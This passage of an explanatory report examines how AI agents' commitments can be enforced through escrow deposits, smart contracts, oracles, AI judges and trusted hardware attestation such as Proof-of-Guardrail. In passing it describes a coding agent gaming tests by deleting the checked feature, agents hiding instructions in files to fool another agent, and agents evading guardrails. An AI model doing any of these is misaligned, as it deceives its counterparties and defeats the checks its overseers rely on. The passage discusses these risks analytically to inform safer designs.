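The deadlines determine who loses when one side stays silent. If silence in the Delivered state led to a refund, the buyer could keep the file, say nothing and get its money back. If silence in the Funded state paid the seller, the seller would never need to send anything. Silence should therefore count against the side whose turn it is to act. As a result, a buyer's agent that goes offline during the review period may pay for a worthless file.

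A contract of this kind also runs only when someone sends it a transaction, so after a deadline passes, the agent that is owed the money has to claim it. The Disputed state depends on a judge, who may be wrong or may not know what happened.

### How large a deposit must be

Escrowing the price is enough to enforce a promise to deliver something for payment. Other promises, such as doing a fair share of joint research, have no price to withhold, so the agent has to put up a deposit.

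Suppose that an agent gains *g* by breaking its promise and loses its deposit *d* if someone catches it, which happens with probability *q*. Breaking the promise gains it *g* − *q* × *d* on average. It does better by keeping the promise if

*q* × *d* > *g*.

In the pooled research example, *g* is always 1, so the deposit must be more than 1 if every breach is caught, more than 2 if half are, and more than 10 if one in ten is.

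The inequality also shows how a deposit that looks large enough can fail. An agent might use a single deposit of 5 to back ten promises and then break them all at once, gaining 10 and losing only 5. Or it might withdraw its deposit before anyone notices the breach, which makes *q* zero, so the deposit has to stay locked long enough for breaches to be discovered.

A deposit that deters cheating may still be too small to compensate the victim. If the buyer pays 3 for the weather data directly, the seller saves only 1 by not sending the file, so a deposit slightly above 1 deters cheating. But if the seller's server fails and the data are lost, that deposit covers less than half of what the buyer paid. The contract could pay forfeited deposits to the victim, although this gives a party a reason to falsely accuse the other. Destroying the deposits avoids that problem but leaves the victim uncompensated.

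### Deposits from both sides

A seller's deposit protects the buyer, but a buyer can also cheat, for example by falsely claiming that the file was wrong. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) proposes a contract in which both sides put up deposits.

The seller publishes the price and the hash of the file and locks its deposit. The buyer then locks the price and a deposit of its own. The seller encrypts the file, signs it and sends it to the buyer, who decrypts it and compares its hash with the published one. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets the price and both get their deposits back. If the buyer complains, it must submit the signed message it received, and the contract checks the hash itself. With deposits of 2 each, the weather sale would have these outcomes:

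| What the seller sends | What the buyer does | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right file | Accepts | 2 | 2 |
| The right file | Complains and submits the right file | 2 | 0 |
| The right file | Submits nonsense or never responds | −3 | 0 |
| A wrong file, signed | Complains and submits it | −2 | 0 |

The buyer does best by accepting the correct file and complaining about a wrong one. The seller can expect this, so it sends the correct file. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that honesty is the only equilibrium in which neither side would ever want to change course partway through, and that any deposit above zero is enough. The deposit can be this small because the contract already holds the price. The buyer can't get its 3 back by keeping quiet about a good file, and a small deposit gives it a reason to respond.

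However, the proof appears to leave out one of the buyer's options. If the seller sends a message that nobody can decrypt, the proof assumes that the buyer will forward it to the contract, which then destroys the price and both deposits, so the buyer loses 5. But under the contract's rules, the buyer could accept the useless message, get its deposit back and lose only 3. A seller who expected this would send nonsense and collect 3 without preparing any data. Delivering the encrypted file through the blockchain would prevent this, because the contract could read what the seller sent, but it would be expensive for a large file.

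The contract also has no deadline for the buyer's response, so if the buyer's agent breaks down after delivery, the price and both deposits stay locked permanently. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari say their analysis doesn't cover a party willing to lose money to harm the other.

The buyer must also know the hash of the right file in advance. This is realistic for a published software package, but not for tomorrow's weather readings, whose hash nobody can know yet. Even for existing data, a hash is useful only if the buyer trusts whoever vouched for the file. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) notes that most academic work on replacing the third party has concerned digital goods whose delivery can be determined mechanically.

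For physical goods, the contract has to rely on the buyer to confirm delivery. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes an escrow for an item with price *x*. The seller locks 2*x*, and the buyer also locks 2*x*, made up of the price and a deposit of *x*. Once the buyer confirms that the item has arrived, the seller withdraws 3*x* and the buyer withdraws *x*. A buyer who never confirms loses the deposit, but the seller loses the item and the 2*x* it locked.

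### What locked money costs

That escrow ties up 4*x* to make a sale worth *x*. The owners can't use the money while it is locked, so the cost is the deposit times the interest rate times the length of the lock. At 5% a year, locking 2 for a week costs about 0.002, which is negligible in a trade where each side gains 2.

But promises that are hard to check need larger deposits, often for longer. If only one breach in twenty is caught, the research agents need deposits of more than 20. A year's interest on that is more than 1 each, which is everything they would gain by cooperating. An agent also has to own the money. One that makes a thousand sales a day and locks 2 for a week on each has 14,000 tied up at any time. Deposits therefore favour agents with rich principals, and Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari accept that larger deposits raise the barrier to trade.

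Agents that expect to earn money could instead pledge part of their earnings. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate how much players must share for cooperation to become the better choice whatever the others do. In the research example, each agent might keep a share *s* of its own payoff and give the rest to the other. Against a cooperator, cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 3*s*. Against a defector, cooperating yields 3(1 − *s*) and defecting yields 1. Cooperation is better in both cases if *s* is below two thirds, so each agent must give away more than a third of what it earns.

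This contract doesn't need to detect defection, which helps when earnings are easier to measure than conduct. But it must be able to collect the earnings, and an agent could try to have them paid elsewhere. Larger groups may also need to share more. In one three-player game that Willis and colleagues studied, each player could keep at most three fifths of its earnings.

### A pledge that binds everyone or nobody

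Deposits bring back the question of who goes first. If A locks a deposit that it forfeits by defecting, A will cooperate, and B can defect and get 3. A would rather wait until B has locked a deposit too, and B would rather wait for A. A contract can avoid this by binding nobody until everyone has signed and paid:

```
parties = {A, B}
terms   = hash of the agreed text
joined  = {}
state   = OPEN

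join(p):
    require state is OPEN and now < signing_deadline
    require p is in parties and not in joined
    require p has signed terms and paid in 1.5
    add p to joined
    if joined equals parties: state = BOUND

settle(breakers):
    require caller is the judge
    require state is BOUND and now < verdict_deadline
    state = CLOSED
    repay 1.5 to each party not in breakers
    destroy the rest

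refund():
    require (state is OPEN and now >= signing_deadline)
         or (state is BOUND and now >= verdict_deadline)
    state = CLOSED
    repay 1.5 to each party in joined
```

Suppose A joins first. Its deposit of 1.5 is locked, but it hasn't promised anything yet, so B can't take advantage of it. If B never joins, A gets its deposit back after the deadline, and the two play the original game and get 1 each. If B joins, the same transaction binds them both. If the judge catches every breach, each does better by cooperating, because the 1.5 it would forfeit is more than the 1 it would gain by defecting, and both get 2. Apart from the interest lost on the deposit, joining is never worse than staying out, so it doesn't matter who signs first.

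The last party to sign still has a small advantage, because it can wait until just before the deadline and join only if the deal still looks good. This is the same free option as in the token swap, and a short signing period limits it.

Economists call this kind of pledge an assurance contract. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter runs one for each project, and Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could use them to fund projects and companies. They also suggest that agents developing AI could commit not to build systems above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards, as long as others commit to the same. If the pledge needs every agent's signature, a single agent can block it by refusing to sign. The code could instead bind the signatories once, say, eight of ten agents have signed, but then each agent might prefer to be one of the two that haven't.

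## Why do smart contracts sometimes fail to deliver what was agreed?

The escrow for the weather data and the research pledge both rely on a judge to decide whether someone broke the deal. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a smart contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court system in one. That description fits the paper's example, in which one agent hires another for a computation and the contract checks a cryptographic proof that the computation is complete. Most work comes with no such proof, so a contract can run exactly as written and still pay the wrong party.

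### Facts that a contract cannot observe

A smart contract can't look things up itself, because the computers that run its code must all get the same result and a website may give different answers at different moments (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). The contract therefore receives information about the outside world only when someone sends it a report. Engineers call the source of such a report an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is the oracle problem.

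Oracles work fairly well for measured facts such as a price or a temperature. Several operators can each submit a reading, and if the contract uses the middle one, a briber has to corrupt about half of the operators. Even so, Kota cites 41 attacks in 2022 that manipulated oracles and cost blockchain financial services over $400 million.

The quality of work is harder to report. Suppose A hires B's coding agent to fix a bug, and the contract releases the money if the fix passes a set of automated tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 fixes by AI agents, without telling them who or what wrote each one. Even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their reviews, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others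 were just badly written.

The reviewers also rejected 32% of the 47 human-written fixes that METR gave them, even though the projects had already accepted those fixes. OpenAI notes that tests written to check one particular fix may also reject other correct ones. The AI fixes came from models released in 2024 and 2025, which had only one attempt each, so the figures for current agents may differ.

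A research report has no tests that a contract could run. *RAILS* (2026) reviewed the main protocols agents use to pay and found that none determines whether the work met the obligation, so the parties have to name a judge to decide.

### Who can judge the work

The buyer knows best what it wanted, but even without a bribe it gains by rejecting good work, since it may keep a copy of the report and get its money back. The seller can try to fool the buyer's agent by inventing figures that nobody will check before the review deadline, or by hiding instructions in the file. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on trading agents, warns that an agent can embed such instructions in its messages to another.

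A panel of strangers has no stake in the deal, so its members need a reason to be careful. UMA, which settles disputes for the betting site Polymarket, uses deposits:

1. Someone states the outcome and posts a deposit, usually $750 according to Polymarket.
2. Anyone has two hours to dispute the statement by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the statement stands. Kota puts the share of disputed statements at about 1.5%.
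3. If someone does, the holders of UMA's tokens cast sealed votes and open them later. According to UMA, voters must lock up money, and those who vote inaccurately lose some of it.

UMA has no measure of accuracy other than the vote, so a voter earns money by voting as it expects the others to vote. This often means voting for the truth, because that is the easiest answer for strangers to converge on, but it may not when the question is vague. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over $200 million in trades on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. The panel decided it was not, and some traders complained that a few large holders had too much control.

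When token holders vote on an outcome, an attacker can bribe them or buy tokens and vote itself. In March 2025, a Polymarket market worth about $7 million on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved as "yes", although nobody had confirmed a deal. ForkLog reported that one holder had cast a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Other voters must have chosen the same side to make a majority, perhaps because they expected it to win. Polymarket called the result unexpected but refused refunds (Malwa, 2025).

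A language model can read a report cheaply and in seconds. Kota tested three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) on 1,189 questions from another betting site, using the same search results for each. The best model was right on 82.4% of questions, and a vote among the three raised this only to 83.4%, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some switched to another model's confident but wrong answer. On the 47% of questions where all three gave the same answer with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, so Kota proposes sending only the rest to people. Wen and colleagues found that the best of five models matched the decision of UMA's panel in 89.6% of 259 disputed markets, though the panel may have been wrong in some of them. Newer models would probably do better on both tests.

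Better accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't protect a model against a seller that is trying to fool it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) has the parties fix a model and its instructions at signing and record its first verdict, so an agent can't keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. But a seller with its own copy of the model could test versions of a bad report in private until one passes. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) cites several studies in which subtle changes to a text changed a model's verdict. An attacker could also bribe whoever runs the model. The blockchain can't run it instead, partly because, as *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) points out, identical models on different computers may give slightly different results.

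An arbitrator, usually a human expert, can ask questions and consider evidence that nobody anticipated. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming the arbitrator and the standard of evidence in advance, but notes that this works only at human speed. The fee would also exceed the value of many small deals. A seller with 1,000 in escrow could offer a single arbitrator a bribe of almost that much for a favourable verdict. An arbitrator who depends on repeat business from a large seller may favour that seller without a bribe. Mao and colleagues include collusion against escrow among their twelve types of attack, but consider it more speculative than most because fewer sources document it.

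### How mistaken verdicts change the deposit

The rule *q* × *d* > *g* assumes that only cheats lose their deposits. Suppose the judge also punishes an honest party with probability *f*. Breaking the promise now yields *g* − *q* × *d* on average, and keeping it yields −*f* × *d*. The agent does better by keeping the promise if

(*q* − *f*) × *d* > *g*.

If the judge punishes 90% of cheats and 10% of honest parties, and *g* is 1, the deposit must exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25. At that deposit, an honest agent loses about 0.125 on average each time it keeps its promise.

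| *q* | *f* | Deposit must exceed | Honest agent's average loss at that deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.72 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |

The third row uses the share of good human fixes that METR's reviewers rejected. METR did not measure how often those reviewers would catch a deliberate cheat, so the 0.9 is an assumption.

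In the pooled research example, mutual cooperation is worth 1 more to each agent than mutual defection. The smallest workable deposit costs an honest agent *f*/(*q* − *f*) on average, which is below 1 only if *q* is more than twice *f*. In the last row it is above 1, so the agents would do better not to sign. If *q* and *f* are equal, no deposit works, because honest agents lose it as often as cheats do. Making the deposit larger than necessary only increases what honest agents lose when the judge makes mistakes.

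Adding a second judge can help much more. Suppose an agent loses its deposit only if two independent judges both find against it. If *q* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1 for each judge, the pair punishes 81% of cheats and 1% of honest agents. The deposit must still exceed 1.25, but the average loss to an honest agent falls from 0.125 to 0.0125. Kota's results suggest that two language models would help less than this, because their mistakes overlap.

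### Who should get a forfeited deposit

A false claim can be profitable if the accuser receives the deposit. If accusing costs nothing, a false claim that wins 1.25 one time in ten earns 0.125 on average, so an agent can profit by accusing every partner it has. More accusations also give the judge more chances to punish an honest agent, so *f* rises.

The usual way to deter false accusations is to make the accuser risk a deposit too. According to UMA, a successful accuser gets half of the other side's deposit, and an unsuccessful one loses its own. If both deposit 100 and a false accusation succeeds with probability *f*, the accuser gains 50 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, so a false accusation is profitable on average only if *f* is above two thirds.

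UMA destroys part of the loser's deposit instead of paying it all to the winner. According to a comment in its code, quoted by Code4rena (2022), this is because the same party might be on both sides. Such a party could dispute its own statement to delay the outcome, and if the winner received the whole deposit, the party would be paying itself.

If the whole deposit were destroyed, honest accusers would not be paid for checking. Base, which runs a blockchain with a similar dispute system, argues that accusers could not afford the cost without a reward. On Polymarket, the reward is usually $375, half of the $750 deposit, which might cover checking a football score but not repeating a month of research. UMA recommends larger deposits for statements that could move large sums.

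### Situations that nobody foresaw

Even a judge that never errs may have to apply terms that don't fit what happened. Lawyers and economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can list every situation in advance.

Suppose a flood destroys the seller's weather station before delivery. The seller offers readings from a station two miles away, which would suit the buyer just as well, but the contract accepts only files signed with the lost station's key. The deadline passes, and the seller forfeits its deposit. The buyer could agree to change the deal, but it has little reason to if it receives the deposit.

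A smart contract can apply only the rules written into it beforehand. If it has no rule for floods, it treats a deadline missed because of a flood like any other missed deadline. A court decides afterwards, when the unexpected facts are known. It can consider what the parties were trying to achieve, excuse someone who couldn't perform because of a disaster, or refuse to enforce a term obtained by fraud. An agent can also exploit gaps in a smart contract's rules. For example, a coding agent that is paid when no test fails might remove the feature that the tests check.

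The same problem affects exact rules outside a blockchain. In the scheme by Ciliberto and colleagues, an agent must prove that each action respects the contract before a checking program will carry it out. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa, and the agent may send the passport only to the consulate. If the consulate handed its visa work to an outside office halfway through, the program would stop the agent from sending the passport there. After 30 days, the family would get back the €300 it had put in escrow, and the agency would get nothing for the hotels it had booked. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement cannot repair a badly written agreement. They suggest reviewed templates for common deals, though these may not cover problems that nobody has met before.

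The parties could instead promise work of "reasonable quality" and let an arbitrator interpret the phrase, but then they have to accept the arbitrator's mistakes and fees. A right to cancel would also help, though it weakens the commitment. For a sale worth a few cents, exact code may still be the best option, because neither side would go to court over it.

### Profiting from the order of transactions

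Transactions usually wait in a public pool before they take effect. The computer that produces the next block chooses which of them to include and in what order. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from this choice. Researchers have mostly studied MEV on the Ethereum blockchain. *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a history of the subject, traces the first warning about MEV to a Reddit post from August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched.

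Suppose an automated exchange sells one unit of a token for 100 and the next for 105, and buys a unit back at the last sale price. An agent submits an order for one unit. A block producer, or a bot that pays the producer to place its orders before and after the agent's, buys first at 100, lets the agent buy at 105, and then sells its own unit back for 105. The agent has paid 5 extra, which goes to the attacker. Mancino and Sevim cite a study of over 11 million Ethereum blocks that found $18.4 million in profits from getting ahead of other people's transactions or holding them back. They regard published totals as lower bounds because researchers can't detect every strategy.

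Bribery can also break promises. When the weather seller posts its key to collect the 3, the buyer can read the key in the pool of pending transactions before the payment goes through. If the buyer can bribe block producers to leave out the seller's transaction until the deadline at noon on Friday, the buyer gets its money back and keeps the file. It would have to bribe every producer until then, so a seller that posts the key days early is much safer than one that waits until the last minute.

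Mao and colleagues suggest that agents set a limit on the price they will accept, or send transactions privately to the people who assemble blocks, though agents then have to trust whoever receives them. Sealed commitments hide an agent's choice until the order is fixed, but *FairTraDEX* (2022) notes that, as in the coin toss, an agent may profit by never opening its commitment. *Towards a Theory of Maximal Extractable Value II* (Chitra, 2023) concludes that neither fixed ordering rules nor a market for the right to order transactions can alone solve the problem for every kind of payoff.

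### The assumption of an honest mediator

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that cooperative AI research has overlooked the risk that mediators may exploit their role, and gives MEV as a real example. Much of this research implicitly relies on a trusted mediator to relay messages, tell agents which actions to take or vouch for how an agent works. A block producer has a similar role and uses what it learns for its own profit. Sun and colleagues expect other mediators to do the same. For example, an agent could pay a mediator to misreport the agent's parameters to its partners, and no single partner could prove the deception.

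In one example, two cars meet at a crossing, and a mediator randomly signals how each should drive. If one goes fast while the other stops, the first gets a payoff of 7 and the second gets 2. If both obey an honest mediator, each averages about 4.3. A driver that bribes the mediator to favour it every time gets 7, so it could pay a bribe of 2 and still be better off. The other driver can't prove bribery from one signal, because an honest mediator might have sent the same one, but a long run of unfavourable signals would look suspicious.

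The criticism applies to any scheme where someone else draws the signal or vouches for the agents. It applies less to the coin toss with sealed numbers, where the players produce the random result themselves. Sun and colleagues support their case with constructed examples and blockchain incidents, not experiments on AI agents. They want researchers to test agents on decentralized commitment devices, and several of the team work for organisations that develop the underlying technology, including Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation.

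They acknowledge that these devices have weaknesses too. Many rely on penalties, which can fail when the gain from cheating, *g*, is occasionally enormous. A deposit that exceeds the usual value of *g* won't deter cheating when *g* is a thousand times larger. In one incident they cite, someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million. Flashbots traced the incident to a service that passes blocks to their producers.

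### Bugs in the contract

A contract can also fail because its code doesn't do what its programmers intended. In May 2025, an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts, even though three security firms had audited it. According to Yellow's *Web3's Security Crisis In 2026*, a shared mathematics library was supposed to detect numbers too large for the space available, but the check failed without warning. This let the attacker claim a huge stake in the exchange's funds for almost nothing.

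Such attacks are still frequent. CertiK, a security company, counted 204 thefts through flaws in code in the first half of 2026, with losses of $151.6 million. These flaws caused more incidents than anything else, but only about 12% of all the money stolen. Another security company, Blockaid, attributed 74% of the money lost to stolen keys and other failures in day-to-day operations (Unchained, 2026). The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that losses from attacks on blockchain financial services were 74% below their 2022 peak, despite a record number of incidents.

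These companies sell protection against such attacks, and they count incidents differently. None of the figures gives the risk for a typical contract, because they don't include the number of contracts in use. A short escrow contract has far fewer places where a bug could occur than an exchange does. Stolen keys are a danger even when the code is perfect, because a contract accepts any transaction with the right signature, whoever sent it.

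## What does trusted hardware prove about an agent?

The owner of an ordinary computer can copy an agent's secret key out of memory and sign anything with it, or show a partner one program and run another. A trusted execution environment (TEE) should prevent both, even when the machine belongs to the party that made the promise.

The protected area inside a TEE is called an enclave. The processor stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing its contents. In many designs, the processor also encrypts the enclave's data in main memory. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a computer imitated in software. Unlike a smart contract, an enclave runs on one machine at close to normal speed, so it can run a language model.

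### How attestation works

Remote attestation shows a distant party, the verifier, which program an enclave started with. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for the verifier, which are the last three steps here:

1. The operator loads a program into the enclave. The processor hashes the code and its starting configuration, and the result is the program's measurement.
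2. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the random number, using a key that the hardware keeps secret.
4. The verifier checks the signature. It then follows a chain of certificates, which are signed statements vouching for keys, from the processor's key back to the manufacturer's.
5. The verifier checks that the report contains the number it sent. Without this check, the operator could send an old report from before it changed the program.
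6. The verifier compares the measurement with that of the program it expects, which it can compute from the published code.

The measurement covers only what the operator loaded at the start. If the program later loads a prompt or a different model, the verifier learns nothing about either unless the program hashes them and adds the hashes to the report. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that this is possible because reports have a field that the program can fill with any data.

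### Keys that the operator cannot use

The same field can tie a key to a program. The program generates a pair of keys inside the enclave, keeps the secret one there, and puts a hash of the public one in the report. A verifier that has read the code and checked the report knows that the secret key belongs to that program and that the program will never reveal it.

From then on, the program can sign promises with its key, and anyone can check them without a new report. The program can also hold money. If the operator sends tokens to a blockchain account that the key controls, only the program can spend them, and the operator can get them back only if the code allows it. Placing a key under rules like this is called key encumbrance, and people can use it for bribery as well as honest trade.

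Program equilibrium requires that each player's moves come from the program it displayed. An enclave key can also guarantee this if the game accepts only moves signed with that key.

The secret key disappears if the enclave shuts down, so a program might save an encrypted copy of its data that only the same program on the same processor can open. But the operator decides which saved copy to restore. If the program is allowed to spend 30 a day and keeps its own count, the operator could restore that morning's copy and reset the count to zero. Putting the limit in a smart contract that holds the money is safer, because the operator can't rewind a blockchain.

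### A buyer that attests its spending rule

Suppose the forecasting firm wants to buy the weather data for 3, and the seller is afraid to send the file first. The firm loads an enclave with an open-weight language model, a prompt to accept a file if the readings are complete and plausible, and a spending rule written in ordinary code. The firm then puts 30 into an account whose key the enclave holds. The rule pays 3 for each accepted file, hands the file to the firm only after the payment appears on the blockchain, and erases rejected files. After a week, it returns any unspent money.

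The seller reads the code, checks the attestation report and looks up the balance. It then encrypts the file so that only the enclave can open it. If the hardware works as it should, the seller now knows that:

- the program started with this model, this prompt and this rule;
- an accepted file leads to a payment of 3, because the model has no power to change the rule;
- the firm can't read the file before paying, or take back the 30 except under the rule.

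The seller doesn't know how the model will judge the file. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same model can give different outputs even for the same input, so proof of what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. The seller could run its own copy of the model on sample files to estimate how often it rejects good ones. Bicakci similarly notes that in a system that scores grant applications, attestation can show that the right model read the unaltered application with the right scoring rules, but not that the score was fair.

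The seller also cannot be sure that the enclave receives true information. The model might check the readings against a public weather service, but everything it receives passes through the firm's network. An encrypted connection can prove that a reply came from that service, but not that the service was right. The enclave may also get the date from outside, in which case the firm could move the clock forward a week to recover its money early. Evidence that a payment has reached the blockchain also comes through the firm, so the program has to verify that evidence itself.

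Another copy of the agent may be running elsewhere. Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody can ensure an agent is unique without tying it to particular hardware, and even then the firm could run a different agent on another machine. This report therefore can't prove that the buyer will keep a promise to buy from nobody else. Extra copies don't endanger the seller's payment, though, because each enclave creates its own key and the seller has checked the balance that this enclave's key controls.

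Finally, the firm can switch the machine off or disconnect it. The firm gains nothing by doing so in this sale, because it never gets the file. But if the enclave had promised to pay compensation for a late delivery, the firm could avoid paying by switching the machine off. A smart contract can reduce this risk by holding the money and paying the partner if the enclave hasn't signed anything by a deadline.

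All this assumes that the model runs inside the enclave. If the program sends its questions to a commercial model over the internet, the report proves only which service the program contacts and which model it requests. The seller must then trust the provider to run that model, unless the provider also attests its own machines. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that does this, with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt.

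### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is software that checks what an agent reads, writes or does and blocks anything unsafe. A developer could falsely claim to use one, and users of a remote agent couldn't tell. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way for the developer to prove the claim without publishing the agent.

An open-source program containing the guardrail goes into the enclave first, and the processor measures it. The developer then loads the agent as a secret input. The program passes the agent's messages and any tool use through the guardrail. For each reply, the program requests a report containing a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user can check that the published guardrail ran and that nobody altered the reply afterwards, but learns nothing about the agent's prompt or code.

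Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it as a chatbot on Telegram. The agent used GPT-5.1, and the enclave was one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To test it, they changed the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the report 100 times, and the reply 100 times. Verification caught every change, but they didn't try to break the enclave itself in these tests.

The enclave made guardrail checks and replies 25% to 38% slower, mostly because of encryption and the extra steps to reach the network. Producing a report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. These delays are acceptable for a chatbot. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour (roughly $140 a month), compared with $0.0104 an hour (roughly $8 a month) for the smallest ordinary machine considered suitable. The enclave needs a larger machine because all its software has to stay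 in memory.

The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail can still misjudge a reply. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one guardrail, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Since the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can also search for harmful replies that it lets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while misleading its users. They warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

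The unmeasured agent might get around the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only a prompt, which can't execute anything by itself. Users also have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly, as well as the outside services that supply the models.

The same design could enforce a spending rule on an agent while its developer keeps the agent secret. It may work better for spending rules than for guardrails, because ordinary code can apply a limit of 3 per file exactly, while a guardrail can only estimate whether a reply is harmful.

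### What the verifier still has to trust

The chain of certificates ends with the manufacturer. If the manufacturer vouched for a key held outside a real TEE, by mistake or under pressure, false reports would look genuine. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both supplies the machine and vouches for it.

An enclave can also leak secrets through side channels, which are clues such as how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses. For example, the tool TDXRay lets the host trace the memory use of virtual machines running under Intel's TDX. In a notice about this work, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD described the techniques as known and outside what SEV-SNP protects against, and recommended existing safeguards such as code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets. Developers can write a short signing program that way, but doing the same for an entire language model and the software around it would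 be much harder.

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploited how server TEEs encrypt memory, using a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. According to Sakurai, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the encryption key. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up that protection when it raised SGX's encrypted memory limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

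Battering RAM redirected memory addresses to read or corrupt protected data on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. It worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP, and KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the device costs under 50 euros. WireTap extracted the keys that SGX machines use to sign attestation reports. Its discoverers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection.

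In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory and to TDX, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but the owner of a machine already does. Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel machine that attestation rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for AI chips with a report from a different computer, while their own computer ran the work without protection.

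Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new attack doesn't change the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update, so they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

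### Attacks without physical access

Some attacks published in 2026 need only control of the host, the software that starts and manages the protected virtual machines. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misled AMD's security processor during startup, which let an attacker read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported a 100% success rate. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) tricked the same processor in a related way.

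Manufacturers can often repair software flaws. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how the company issues updates, after which verifiers can use attestation to check that a machine has them. The check works only if a machine can't misreport its version.

AMD tried to protect the signing keys of newer firmware, the software that runs on the security processor, with a chain of hashes. The chip hashes a secret seed over and over. New firmware gets a value from early in the chain, and older firmware gets a later one. The chip derives its signing key from that value. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, someone who breaks old firmware can't work out a newer version's key. But anyone who learns the seed can compute every version's key.

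Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the seed from a chip in AMD's EPYC Milan series, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest update makes a verifier no safer with these chips. They quote AMD's reply that no action was necessary, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. That isn't very reassuring, since the chain was meant to contain the damage from flaws in old firmware. The result doesn't show that later generations have the same weakness, and a cautious verifier could refuse reports from Milan chips.

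### When the owner is the one who might cheat

TEEs are easiest to trust when the owner of the machine has little reason to attack them. A hospital might use one to keep patient records private from a cloud company, which would risk its business if it attacked its own servers by soldering devices onto them. But if an agent makes a promise while running on its principal's machine, the principal can tamper with the hardware in private for as long as it likes, and it gains directly if the agent breaks the promise.

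In the weather sale, a firm that could forge a report would run an ordinary program, keep the account's key itself, and take each file without paying, saving 3 per file. If the prices were in dollars, the firm would recover the cost of $1,000 equipment after 334 files, and it could keep forging reports with the same stolen key until the manufacturer revoked it. The seller can limit the damage by stopping after the first missing payment, but the firm may have many other sellers to cheat.

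The owner can also choose a vulnerable machine. In March 2026, a researcher claimed to have extracted an important SGX key from an older Intel chip. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked the latest fixes and the recommended settings. That is a reasonable defense when the owner wants the machine to be secure, but an owner who plans to cheat can arrange all of those conditions. Attestation should expose missing updates, as long as the attacker hasn't obtained a key from an up-to-date machine.

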